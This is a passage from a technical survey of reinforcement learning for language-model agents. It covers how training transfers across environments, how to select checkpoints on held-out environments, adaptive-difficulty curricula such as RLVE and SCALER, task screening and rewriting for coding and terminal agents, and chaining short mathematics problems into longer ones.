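Hiding the list lowered the untrained model's score by 8.5 points but lowered the score of the agent that had trained with it by only 4.8. If training had made the agent more dependent on the list, its drop would have been the larger one. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld did not help either agent. The students conclude that the interface was not the cause. They suggest that BabyAI's short tasks reward going straight for the nearest plausible object, a habit that fails on chores with several stages. In one ALFWorld rollout, the trained agent had to heat an apple, found none in the fridge, and picked up a potato instead.

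The student project has the better design, because it changes only the list, but it is too small to be conclusive. Training raised the BabyAI score by only about 5 points, compared with 25 for the same model in the study by Xi and colleagues, so the agents may never have specialised enough to develop the problem. With 50 BabyAI test games, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. In ALFWorld, the untrained model solved just one of 80 games, so its score could hardly fall, and the potato mistake may have nothing to do with BabyAI training. The students also did not test the larger model or WebShop, where the big loss occurred.

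No evidence therefore supports the list as the explanation, though the project's results do not rule it out. To settle the question, researchers could train the larger model to nearly 90% in BabyAI several times with the list and several times without it, then compare the agents in WebShop.

### Several environments in sequence

One response to poor transfer is to train in more environments. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. They report that agents largely kept their earlier skills, and the results support this reasonably well. Scores in the first environment fell by an average of 2 points during the second stage, and the largest drop was 9 points, when an agent moved from TextCraft to SearchQA. Their claim that these agents did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained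 only there is too generous, because the two-stage agents scored 2.3 points lower on average and did better in only 5 of the 20 pairs.

The effects on the three environments outside each pair were harder to predict. Training in either WebShop or ALFWorld alone improved the BabyAI score. Training in WebShop and then ALFWorld raised it from the untrained model's 67.0 to 76.3, but the reverse order lowered it to 49.7. Testing the effect of each environment separately would not have predicted this drop, so the agent needs a new test outside its training environments after every stage.

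In longer runs, agents trained in all five environments in sequence ended up about as good as an agent trained on a random mixture of all the tasks, although they forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Mixing is a sensible way to cover environments the developer already has. This comparison provides no evidence about unfamiliar environments, because the agents had trained in all five and none was left to test them on.

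### Which environments do the least damage

If a developer can train in only a few environments, it would help to know which ones transfer best. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

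The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models. They trained one with 20 updates of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table gives results for the second model after 150 updates in each environment, averaged over the last four checkpoints and three runs.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Average rollout length | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other three |
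|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Every agent got worse in every environment it was not trained in, so the best training environment is the one that reduced performance elsewhere the least. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, mostly found small gains. The results may differ because the Llama model had already been trained in three of the four environments and so had more performance to lose.

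Liu and colleagues find that two properties of the training environment are associated with smaller performance losses: the richness of its state information, measured by how much text the agent reads at each step, and its planning complexity. Realism and textual similarity between the two environments seemed to matter less. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract puzzles scored 13.0 in SciWorld, while one trained on ALFWorld's household chores, which resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks, scored 10.0. Both scored below the starting model's 18.0.

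To estimate planning complexity, they ran the second starting model 128 times in each environment with a limit of 50 steps, and counted every failure as 50 steps. If the model succeeds with probability s and its successful rollouts take L steps on average, the estimate is

$$\text{average length} = sL + 50(1 - s)$$

This number depends mostly on the failure rate. The starting model solved 14% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures contribute about 43 of Sokoban's 44 steps, and the formula implies that successful rollouts took only about 7 steps. The same calculation gives about 8 steps for WebShop, 13 for ALFWorld and 14 for SciWorld. Sokoban gets the highest estimate because the model usually fails at it, even though its successful solutions appear to be the shortest. "Planning complexity" in this study therefore mostly measures how hard the environment is for the starting model. The difference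 between Sokoban and ALFWorld is also only about one standard error.

The evidence for planning complexity is only correlational, and with four environments many other properties would fit the ranking. One candidate is the gain in the training environment, since SciWorld had the smallest gain and the smallest losses elsewhere, and ALFWorld had the largest of both. To check this, Liu and colleagues continued training in Sokoban to 300 updates, which raised the gain there to 68.4 points, above ALFWorld's. The average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7 points, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7, so the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the losses. Longer training did increase them, however. In SciWorld, going from 150 to 240 updates doubled the gain and nearly doubled the average loss elsewhere, from 2.2 to 4.0 points, but a validation set of SciWorld tasks would have shown only the gain.

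Liu and colleagues also tested richness experimentally, by adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations in half of the training rollouts. For instance, they placed a monitor that displays a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Combined scores in the other environments were higher with the added text in all six comparisons, by 6–33% when calculated from the reported success rates. This is good evidence that the added text helps, but it may work by teaching the agent to ignore clutter rather than by giving it more useful information to process. Even with the added text, the agent scored below its starting model in 14 of 15 cases, so the text mostly reduced losses rather than producing gains.

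Another of their experiments shows that choosing a model by its validation accuracy in the training environment can select one that does much worse elsewhere. They trained the first starting model in ALFWorld with and without written reasoning before each action. The version without reasoning scored 4 points higher on ALFWorld, at 77%, but only 0.8% on WebShop, compared with 15.2% for the version with reasoning.

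### Harder questions that gave no warning

The sharpest failure occurred in models that answer single questions without tools. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on stories that test theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe. In a typical story, a character leaves the room before someone moves an object, and the model must say where the character will look for it. The researchers trained models on every combination of three datasets for 10 epochs and kept each model's best checkpoint on held-out validation questions.

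| Training | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (never trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 |

Each model improved greatly on its own dataset, but none improved meaningfully on OpenToM. The model trained on ExploreToM fell from 27% to 14.5% on FANToM, a drop of more than three standard errors. Even a small change of format stopped transfer. The model trained on FANToM's two-choice questions scored 91.5% on them, but 40.9% when it had to list the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%.

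Harder validation questions would not have revealed the problem. HiToM groups its questions by order. A second-order question asks what one character thinks another believes, and higher orders add more layers. A model trained on the first three orders scored 94.2% on the fourth, which it had never seen, up from 34.2% before training. It scored lower on the simpler orders it was trained on, with 73.3% on the first, 77.5% on the second and 86.7% on the third. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found patterns in HiToM's story templates that become more useful at higher orders. They do not identify the patterns, but the flat scores on other datasets support their conclusion.

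Early stopping could not have helped these runs. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets stayed roughly flat throughout training, so there was no good early checkpoint to keep. An out-of-distribution validation set would still have been useful, because it would have shown the researchers that the training data was the problem.

### A widening gap is not always a loss

In other runs, agents improve in unfamiliar conditions, but more slowly than in familiar ones. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent to look up places, distances and ticket prices with twelve tools, and tested its checkpoints under changed conditions. One test surrounded the request with long, irrelevant details. Another changed a familiar tool's description to prohibit its old use, so the agent had to switch to a new tool.

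| Update | Familiar conditions | Irrelevant details | Changed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
| 80 | 73.6 | 54.8 | 63.2 |
| 160 | 81.8 | 55.7 | 66.0 |
| 280 | 91.4 | 61.0 | 68.7 |

Between updates 40 and 280, the gap between the familiar test and the changed-tool test grew from about 6 points to 23. A developer who stopped when the gap began to grow would have kept the checkpoint at update 40, which was the worst of the four in every column. The agent's accuracy in the unfamiliar condition, compared with earlier checkpoints and the starting model, is a better guide to when to stop.

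Training can also transfer well to quite different kinds of work. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks. These tasks typically took 30 to 40 tool-calling turns. The model improved on all five outside benchmarks they report, by 2.8 to 9.6 points. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training tasks included no software engineering. The largest gain was on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with the training environment. There was only one run, so it's unclear whether the length of the tasks, their variety or the size of the model made the difference.

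### A validation set that includes other environments

A validation set can detect more kinds of failure if it holds out more than individual tasks. *Connect the Dots* (2026), for example, tests checkpoints on harder instances of the training environments, on longer sequences of tasks and in new domains. The table shows what each kind of held-out material adds.

| Held out from training | Failure it can reveal | A failure it could miss |
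|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | Memorised answers | The BabyAI agent's decline in WebShop |
| Difficulty levels | Skills that work only on short or easy tasks | The patterns in HiToM's templates |
| Tools and formats | Reliance on particular names or answer formats | Poor planning in a different kind of task |
| Whole environments | Habits that suit only the training environment | Damage in environments the developer did not include |

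Validating on one extra environment is often not enough. For the BabyAI agent, a validation set from TextCraft would have shown a gain of about 6 points, one from ALFWorld a small gain, and one from SearchQA a small loss that could have been noise. Only WebShop would have shown a clear loss. This is a problem for the approach in *OoD-Bench* (2021), a study of image classifiers, which selects models on data that resembles neither the training set nor the test set. The approach assumes, as the study acknowledges, that a model that does well on one unfamiliar distribution will do well on another.

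Testing in several environments during training is feasible but adds many rollouts. In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues trained on 16 tasks per update with eight rollouts each, or 19,200 rollouts over 150 updates. Testing ten checkpoints once on 200 tasks from each of three other environments would take 6,000 more, almost a third as many. Even then, small losses would be hard to detect. Suppose that, of all the tasks in an environment, a checkpoint fails 10% that the starting model solved and solves 5% that it failed. The true loss is 5 points, but with 200 tasks the standard error of the measured difference is about 2.7 points. Testing fewer checkpoints would save rollouts, but developers might then miss when a decline began.

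They also need a rule for combining the scores. In a simple average, a large gain in the training environment could hide a collapse elsewhere. One alternative is to exclude any checkpoint that scores clearly below the starting model in another environment, then keep the remaining one with the best in-distribution accuracy. This rule would reject the BabyAI agent if WebShop were in the validation set. It would also let training continue in the run by Lv and colleagues, where scores rose in every condition.

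Once a developer has picked a checkpoint partly for its score on an environment such as WebShop, that environment is no longer an unbiased test of transfer. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which set out the main selection methods for classifiers, treats selection on data from the test distribution as a special case. It allows only 20 evaluations on that data, one for each choice of training settings, and forbids early stopping on it because that would require evaluating many checkpoints in every run. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimates the possible leakage by comparing the test accuracy of models chosen this way with that of models chosen on ordinary validation data. Part of the difference may come from choosing a better model, so it is closer to an upper limit on the bias than a measurement of it. The paper recommends using several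 test domains, because it is harder to fit a choice to all of them at once.

A developer with several training environments can choose when to stop training without using the test environment, by holding out one training environment at a time. With five environments, the developer trains five agents, each on a different four, and finds the number of updates that works best on average in the held-out environments. The developer then trains a final agent on all five for that number of updates. This method needs five extra training runs, and the best number of updates for four environments may not be the best for five.

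The remaining safeguard is a sealed test, one that never influences any choice. *RLiD* (2026), which trains agents to solve Sokoban from images, keeps 1,024 puzzles sealed, but they are all Sokoban puzzles. To measure transfer without bias, a developer has to keep a whole environment sealed until training and selection are finished. If the result leads them to change the training, they need another sealed environment to test the next agent.

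## RLVE and environments that get harder as the model improves

If a run has levelled off because its tasks are too easy, the developer can make them harder while training continues. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) automate this in *RLVE* (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments). They wrote 400 small environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and puzzles adapted from programming contests. The models answered single questions without tools, but later projects apply similar ideas to agents that write code and use a terminal.

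### How the difficulty rises

Each RLVE environment has a text template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. The generator takes a difficulty level, which is a whole number from 0 upward. In the sorting environment, the length of the list grows roughly as 3 × 1.1^d at level d, so the model sorts about 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. For each environment separately, training follows these steps:

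1. Set the lowest level ℓ and the highest level h to 0.
2. For each new problem, draw a level at random from ℓ to h, with equal chances. The model makes 16 attempts.
3. Count the attempts and the correct answers on problems at level h only.
4. After at least 128 attempts at level h, compute the success rate. If it is 90% or more, raise h by 1. Reset both counts in either case.
5. If the range now covers more than four levels, raise ℓ so that it covers exactly four.

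Suppose the range for sorting is levels 3–6. After eight problems at level 6, the model has sorted correctly in 113 of 128 attempts, or 88%, so the range stays the same and the count starts again. At the next check it gets 117 of 128, or 91%, so the range moves to 4–7 and the model no longer practises level 3.

With 16 rollouts per problem, a task with a 90% success rate still gives a mixed group of successes and failures 81% of the time, so a 90% threshold is not as late as it might seem. A bigger weakness is that the difficulty range never moves back down. If its attempts are independent, a model whose true success rate is 87% has about a 14% chance of passing any one check by luck, and it gets another chance at every check. The range also includes three easier levels, which limit the harm from moving up too early.

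Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, use a rule that can also lower the difficulty:

$$d_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(d_t + \beta(\text{acc}_t - \tau),\ 0,\ D\big)$$

Here acc is the latest success rate, τ is the target rate, β sets how fast the difficulty level adjusts, and the clip keeps that level between 0 and the environment's maximum D. If the model forgets a skill, its success rate drops below the target and the problems get easier.

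### Adaptive against static difficulty

Zeng and colleagues tested whether adaptation helps by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They compared the adaptive difficulty range with static ranges of levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. The in-distribution test had 4,000 new problems from the training environment, spread evenly over levels 0–19. The out-of-distribution test had 2,500 problems at levels 0–4 from 50 environments held out of training.

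With difficulty levels 0–1, the model eventually mastered all the problems, the share of useful ones fell to zero, and accuracy flattened on both tests. With levels 0–100, useful problems never ran out, but they were scarce and the model learned slowly. Many of the other problems were impossible for it to solve. For example, a sorting list at level 100 would have around 41,000 numbers, while the model could write at most 8,192 tokens. The range 0–20 nearly matched the difficulty of the in-distribution test, an advantage that a developer would not normally have, yet the adaptive run did as well or better on that test. Zeng and colleagues present these results as training curves and give no figure for the size of the gap.

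They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 updates of adaptive training, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. They also trained the same models with a static range of 0–20 in every environment, which covers every level the adaptive runs reached. The static runs did consistently worse, but the paper again gives no number for the gap.

The table uses a hypothetical model to show why covering the right difficulty levels is not enough. It lists the model's success rate at each level and the resulting chance that a group contains both passes and failures, assuming pass-or-fail rewards.

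| Level | Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 8–20 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer samples evenly from levels 0–20, only 19% of groups are mixed. Under RLVE, the model has just passed level 4, so it trains on levels 2–5, and 53% of groups are mixed. RLVE's training algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has 128 useful ones. That would take about 10,900 rollouts per update with the static range and 3,900 with the adaptive one. (Levels 4–7 would be better still, at 84%, so RLVE's rule is a cautious one.)

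DAPO fills every batch with groups whose rewards differ, so a static run gets as many useful groups per update as an adaptive run, but it has to generate more samples to find them. If the static run still learns less per update, its groups must be less useful on average. Partial credit may be one reason. The sorting reward is the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power. Two failed attempts at a 20-number list, with 10 and 12 numbers in place, earn about 0.001 and 0.006. DAPO keeps a group with these rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation can make the resulting advantages as large as those from a big difference in reward. A static run may therefore spend much of its training comparing bad answers with slightly worse ones. Zeng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

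The comparison over 256 environments also does not show how much the timing matters. In an environment where the adaptive run reached only level 2, the static run had 21 levels, 18 of them harder than any in the adaptive run. The OOD test used levels 0–4, which made up less than a quarter of the static training problems. The adaptive models may have won partly because they practised more at the difficulty of the test. A better control would train a new model on all the problems from an adaptive run in shuffled order, so that the two runs differed only in the order of the problems.

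Experiments with fixed datasets suggest that order alone matters little. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent gain from easy-to-hard training over uniform sampling on deductive reasoning, across several models and training methods. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard schedule beat random order on Sudoku (20.5% to 16.4%) but lost on programming problems (58.0% to 60.7%). Removing hard problems had a clearer effect. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), models trained on only easy and medium problems did better than models trained on the full dataset. Much of RLVE's advantage could likewise come from withholding problems that the model cannot yet solve.

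### More difficulty or more environments

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of training environments while keeping difficulty adaptive. They trained the same four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each set containing the smaller ones, and tested them on the 50 held-out environments. Every model's accuracy improved with each expansion.

The smallest set contained only multiplication, which can supply endless new problems at ever higher levels, but this did not make up for the lack of variety. The models trained on 256 environments also had fewer chances to reach higher levels in each one. RLVE samples 384 problems at a time, so each of 256 environments gets one or two, and collecting eight problems at the top of a four-level range can take about 20 updates. A single environment collects that many in every update. So the gain from more environments probably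 didn't come from harder problems. But there was only one set of each size, so the gain may also have depended on which environments were added, not just how many.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion with the amount of data held fixed. It compares training on 20,000 problems from one environment with training on 5,000 from each of four, all about understanding or testing code. The model trained on the mixture did better on mathematics benchmarks, which are out-of-distribution for both models, and overfit less to easy programming problems.

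Both changes together can improve a model that has stopped improving. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 136,000 problems until its gains stopped. Training it on all 400 RLVE environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, using about 1,100 hours on H100 GPUs. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours added only 0.49 points. This is good evidence that the model could still improve, but the new training changed the kinds, number and difficulty of problems all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

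Adaptive environments do not always beat a fixed dataset. Xu and colleagues used a language model to turn programming problems into 2,739 environments, then compared their method, SCALER, with RLVE and with two fixed sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the average over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
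| DeepMath, 103,000 problems | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| RLVE | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER | 40.2 | 54.3 |

With the smaller model, RLVE did worse than both fixed datasets. SCALER came first, but its lead depends on its settings. It retires an environment after five consecutive updates with no correct answers, or five at the maximum level. When Xu and colleagues changed five to ten, the smaller model's average fell to 38.1, below its averages with both fixed datasets. That drop is larger than SCALER's lead, although they describe SCALER as not very sensitive to such settings. The setting they kept was also the best of the three they tried on these same benchmarks, so the reported lead is probably a little inflated.

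### Choosing tasks for a coding agent

Developers have begun building RLVE-style environments for agents. Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* has eight shopping environments, covering tasks such as returns and order tracking, and reports early results from training an 8-billion-parameter model. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the numbered levels for agents that build and repair web pages.

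A simpler method is to screen a fixed set of tasks before training. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, started with 36,884 software-repair tasks and removed those that were unsuitable or they could not run and grade reliably, which left 21,681. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model then attempted each task four times. Du and colleagues kept the 2,699 tasks it solved one, two or three times, and used them to train a different, 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

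To measure the effect of screening, they trained on four pools of 951 tasks each and tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks from other code repositories. Each score is the average of the validation checks run after a warm-up period.

| Training pool | Validation success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks from the whole screened range | 67.1% |
| Upper half of the difficulty range | 67.0% |
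| Lower half of the difficulty range | 64.0% |
| Random tasks, unscreened | No improvement over the start |

In the screening attempts, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks in the unscreened pool and always solved 13.4%, so the pool offered little to learn from. The remaining tasks, about 132, had mixed results, compared with 951 in each of the other pools. Training on only 132 screened tasks would show whether the unscreened pool's problem was its useless tasks or its small number of useful ones.

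The 3-point difference between the two halves is less certain. Each pool had only one run, and Du and colleagues corrected the scores for validation attempts that crashed. Those corrections changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

Screening also goes out of date, because a task's difficulty depends on the model. In the main training run, with eight rollouts per task, 44.7% of groups were uniform in the first epoch, even though every task had given mixed results during screening. One reason is that a different model had done the screening. Another is that four attempts measure difficulty only roughly, so a task that a model solves 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of passing the screen. By the third epoch, the uniform share had risen to 51.4%, because the increase in tasks the agent always solved was larger than the decrease in tasks it never solved. With a different harness (the software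 that connects the model to its tools), the share stayed at about 43%.

Repeating the full screen, with four attempts at each of 21,681 tasks, would take about 87,000 rollouts, more than the roughly 65,000 in the whole three-epoch run. A developer could avoid most of these extra rollouts by using the training rollouts to identify tasks the agent now always solves, and replacing those tasks with ones that used to be too hard.

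### Rewriting tasks for terminal agents

A pool eventually runs out of suitable replacements. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made new tasks by repeatedly rewriting old ones. They began with 500 terminal tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved in at most four of eight attempts and that took it at least 30 turns on average. A team of language-model agents then rewrote each task up to 15 times in succession. Each rewrite added steps, changed the situation in which a step took place, or required a different skill. A new version passed only if a reference solution succeeded, doing nothing failed, and a reviewer found no quality problems.

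The three kinds of rewriting come from a formula for difficulty. Suppose a solution to a task with goal g has L steps, and step t applies skill κ_t in situation σ_{t−1}. Its difficulty is

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[-\log p(\sigma_{t-1}\mid g) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_{t-1}, g)\big]$$

where p measures how common the situation or skill is in general, not how likely a particular model is to reach or use it. If a step's situation has a probability of one in ten and its skill one in four, the step contributes ln 40, or about 3.7. Adding another such step makes the task 3.7 harder, while replacing the skill with a one-in-a-hundred skill makes it 3.2 harder.

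Fan and colleagues measure difficulty by pass rates over eight attempts, which depend on the model. For Claude Opus 5, a single rewrite that added steps lowered the pass rate by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for a new situation and 4.0 for a new skill. After repeated rewriting at the default strength, the pass rate fell to zero for all three models they tested.

The agent trains on the versions in order and moves to the next when it solves at least seven of eight rollouts. This rule advances the agent much sooner than RLVE's, since an agent with a 75% success rate has a 37% chance of passing each set of eight. Over the first 50 updates, the ordered schedule produced more mixed groups than a random one.

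Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others, using the same number of environments for each. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the environments. The table gives each run's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| How the harder tasks were made | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merging tasks the agent failed | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Writing tasks around the agent's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
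| Rewriting tasks in succession | 71.5% | 64.9% |

The models trained on rewritten tasks improved by 14.4 and 18.0 points. Fan and colleagues tested each run on the benchmark every ten updates and reported its highest score, so these scores are probably somewhat too high. That bias affects the three methods similarly, and the lead of 9 or 10 points corresponds to eight or nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The lead is promising evidence that better tasks help, but it does not show how much of the gain came from difficulty, because two of the three kinds of rewriting also made the tasks more varied by introducing new situations or skills. A run on the same number of fresh tasks, no harder than the originals, would help separate the effects of difficulty and variety.

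*K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that a model can fail all four attempts at a task because the grader is faulty. If the reference solution and the grader contain the same mistake, the reference passes and every correct answer fails. This was the leading cause of false zeros in that project. Fan and colleagues' check of the reference solution would not catch it, and under their scheduling rule a broken task would block every later version, because the agent could never solve enough rollouts to move on. SCALER avoids this block by retiring environments that the model keeps failing.

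### Training reward as a stopping signal

When difficulty adapts to the model, training reward no longer shows whether the model is improving. Suppose a model's success rates on levels 3–6 are 98%, 96%, 94% and 91%, for an average of 95%. RLVE then moves the range to levels 4–7. If the model solves 60% of problems at level 7, its average falls to 85%, although it has not become worse at any level. The average recovers as the model improves, then falls again when the difficulty next increases. A rule that stops training when reward levels off, like the one Ghosh and colleagues propose, could end such a run while the model is still learning.

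The level itself is a better signal, because a model that goes from level 6 to level 9 in sorting can sort longer lists than before. However, level 6 in sorting is not comparable with level 6 in Sudoku, and the level cannot show a decline because RLVE never lowers it. The problem is worse when a second model, also in training, sets the difficulty. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that checkpoints then share no fixed scale, and instead measures difficulty by how much work a standard optimisation program needs to solve each problem.

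For early stopping, the developer needs a validation set that stays fixed throughout training and includes problems well beyond the model's current ability. Zeng and colleagues, for example, tested on 4,000 problems from levels 0–19. If they had used only levels 0–3, accuracy would have levelled off near 100% while the model was still learning to solve harder problems.

### Harder tasks that teach nothing new

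A generator can make a task harder without making it more useful. For example, a model training on longer lists to sort may only be learning to copy numbers without losing its place. Xu and colleagues argue that an environment has a limited number of templates and ways to fail, so learning can level off once the model has mastered them, however large the problems get. *AutoGym* (2026) finds that language models often write tasks with convoluted wording that models of similar ability can still solve, and calls their difficulty "largely cosmetic".

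A preset scale can also put useful problems in the wrong order. *Frontier Learning* (2026) therefore searches a generator's settings for those that produce useful training problems, without assuming that a higher setting is always the next step. This may keep more groups mixed, but a mixed group shows only that the model sometimes fails, possibly because of a habit that matters nowhere else. To test whether a higher level is worth adding, a developer could train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same number of updates, one with the new level and one without, and compare them in environments neither has trained in.

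## Chaining short mathematics problems into longer ones

When a model has nearly mastered a set of short problems, a developer can link them into harder ones, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such chains and lengthened them as training went on. Chain length controls difficulty much as skeleton length does in RandomWorld, but the *h1* models answered in one turn without tools.

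### One answer feeds the next problem

The short problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the first answer is $10. Betty then wants a wallet that costs ten times that answer, or $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. The grader checks only the final answer. A model that calculates Weng's pay as 12 × 50 = $600 will price the wallet at $6,000 and fail, even if it does everything else correctly.

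In this chain, the new wallet price can change the second problem's answer, so the program has to recompute it. For chains built from the MATH competition problems, Motwani and colleagues instead rewrote a number without changing its value. With that method, the wallet's price would become "the first answer plus 90", which is still $100, so the published answer would remain correct.

That method is simpler, but a model that remembers the published answer can skip the first problem. *R-Horizon* (2025) builds its chains this way and reports that models often get the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong. The paper suggests that the models had seen the problems during earlier training.

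### Why long chains are hard to learn from

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It completes two steps with probability 0.49, but eight steps with probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.058. The table applies the formula for mixed groups to groups of eight rollouts.

| Steps | Chance of getting all right | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts per mixed group |
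|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.38 | 21 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.11 | 76 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 304 |

By the same arithmetic, chaining is useful once a model has mastered the short problems. At 95% accuracy per step, a single problem gives a mixed group only 34% of the time, but a chain of eight does so 96% of the time. Chains are most informative when the model solves them half the time, and the length at which this happens grows as the model improves. That length is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the per-step success rate, which gives about 2 steps at p = 0.7 and between 13 and 14 at p = 0.95.

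Real models do much worse on chains than this calculation predicts. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the main experiment solved 82.8% of single problems. Independent errors would give 68.5% on pairs and 56.7% on chains of three, but the model solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that a single problem never requires, such as keeping track of earlier results. In one five-problem chain, the untrained model correctly found that a man paid $20 for popsicles, but then started the next problem with 5 gallons of root beer instead of 20. They write the chance of getting step j right, if all earlier steps were right, as

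$$q_j = p\,\sigma_j$$

where p is the accuracy on single problems and σ_j is the reliability of the extra skills needed at step j.

Some of the gap may have simpler causes. Substituting a new number can make a problem harder, and the format of a chained prompt is unfamiliar. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 78% of single problems but only 11.8% of pairs, and one round of training on pairs raised the latter to 35.1%. This quick improvement suggests that some of its failures came from misinterpreting the prompt.

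*R-Horizon* finds that accuracy falls below the independent prediction even when the problems in a prompt are unrelated, and falls further when they are linked. Models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems, and some stopped before answering them all.

### The argument for starting short

Motwani and colleagues analyse a simplified version of GRPO that estimates the gradient from N rollouts. They measure the quality of the estimate by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared size of its average divided by its variance. For long chains, they show that

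$$\text{SNR} \propto N s_h, \qquad s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$$

where s_h is the chance of completing all h steps. To keep the ratio constant, N has to grow as 1/s_h. With a success rate of 0.7 per step, that is a factor of about 17 for eight steps and 300 for sixteen. The improvement available from a perfect gradient shrinks as well, in proportion to the square of the chance of getting all the other steps right. For eight steps, that square is about 0.007.

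In the staged version, the model trains on chains of k steps until it gets step k right with probability at least 1 − ε, then moves to k + 1. Completing H steps with probability c requires an ε of about −ln(c)/H. To finish eight steps half the time, the model has to reach about 91% accuracy on each step before moving to the next. The earlier steps then rarely fail, so N needs to grow only in proportion to H instead of exponentially. Rewarding every correct step would give the same scaling but require a grader for each step.

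The proof assumes that each step's extra skill has its own parameters, so training on short chains cannot improve the skills needed only at later steps. It also assumes that the model does not forget earlier steps, that every step starts with a success rate away from 0 and 1, and that the gradient does not vanish too fast as the model approaches mastery. In a real network, all the skills share weights, so practice on short chains might directly help with later steps, or practice on long chains might damage earlier skills.

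*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) states that a curriculum saves samples when its stages together need fewer than learning the final task directly. To get an exponential advantage, the paper also assumes that each of K stages needs only the K-th root of the number of samples needed for direct training. For example, if direct training took a million samples, three stages would take 100 each, or 300 in total. Experiments would be needed to show whether real tasks can be divided this way.

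A curriculum also needs a first stage that the model can sometimes solve. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests this with chains of calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five parts when earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, but produced no improvement when that training had included only the separate skills.

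### Results on longer chains

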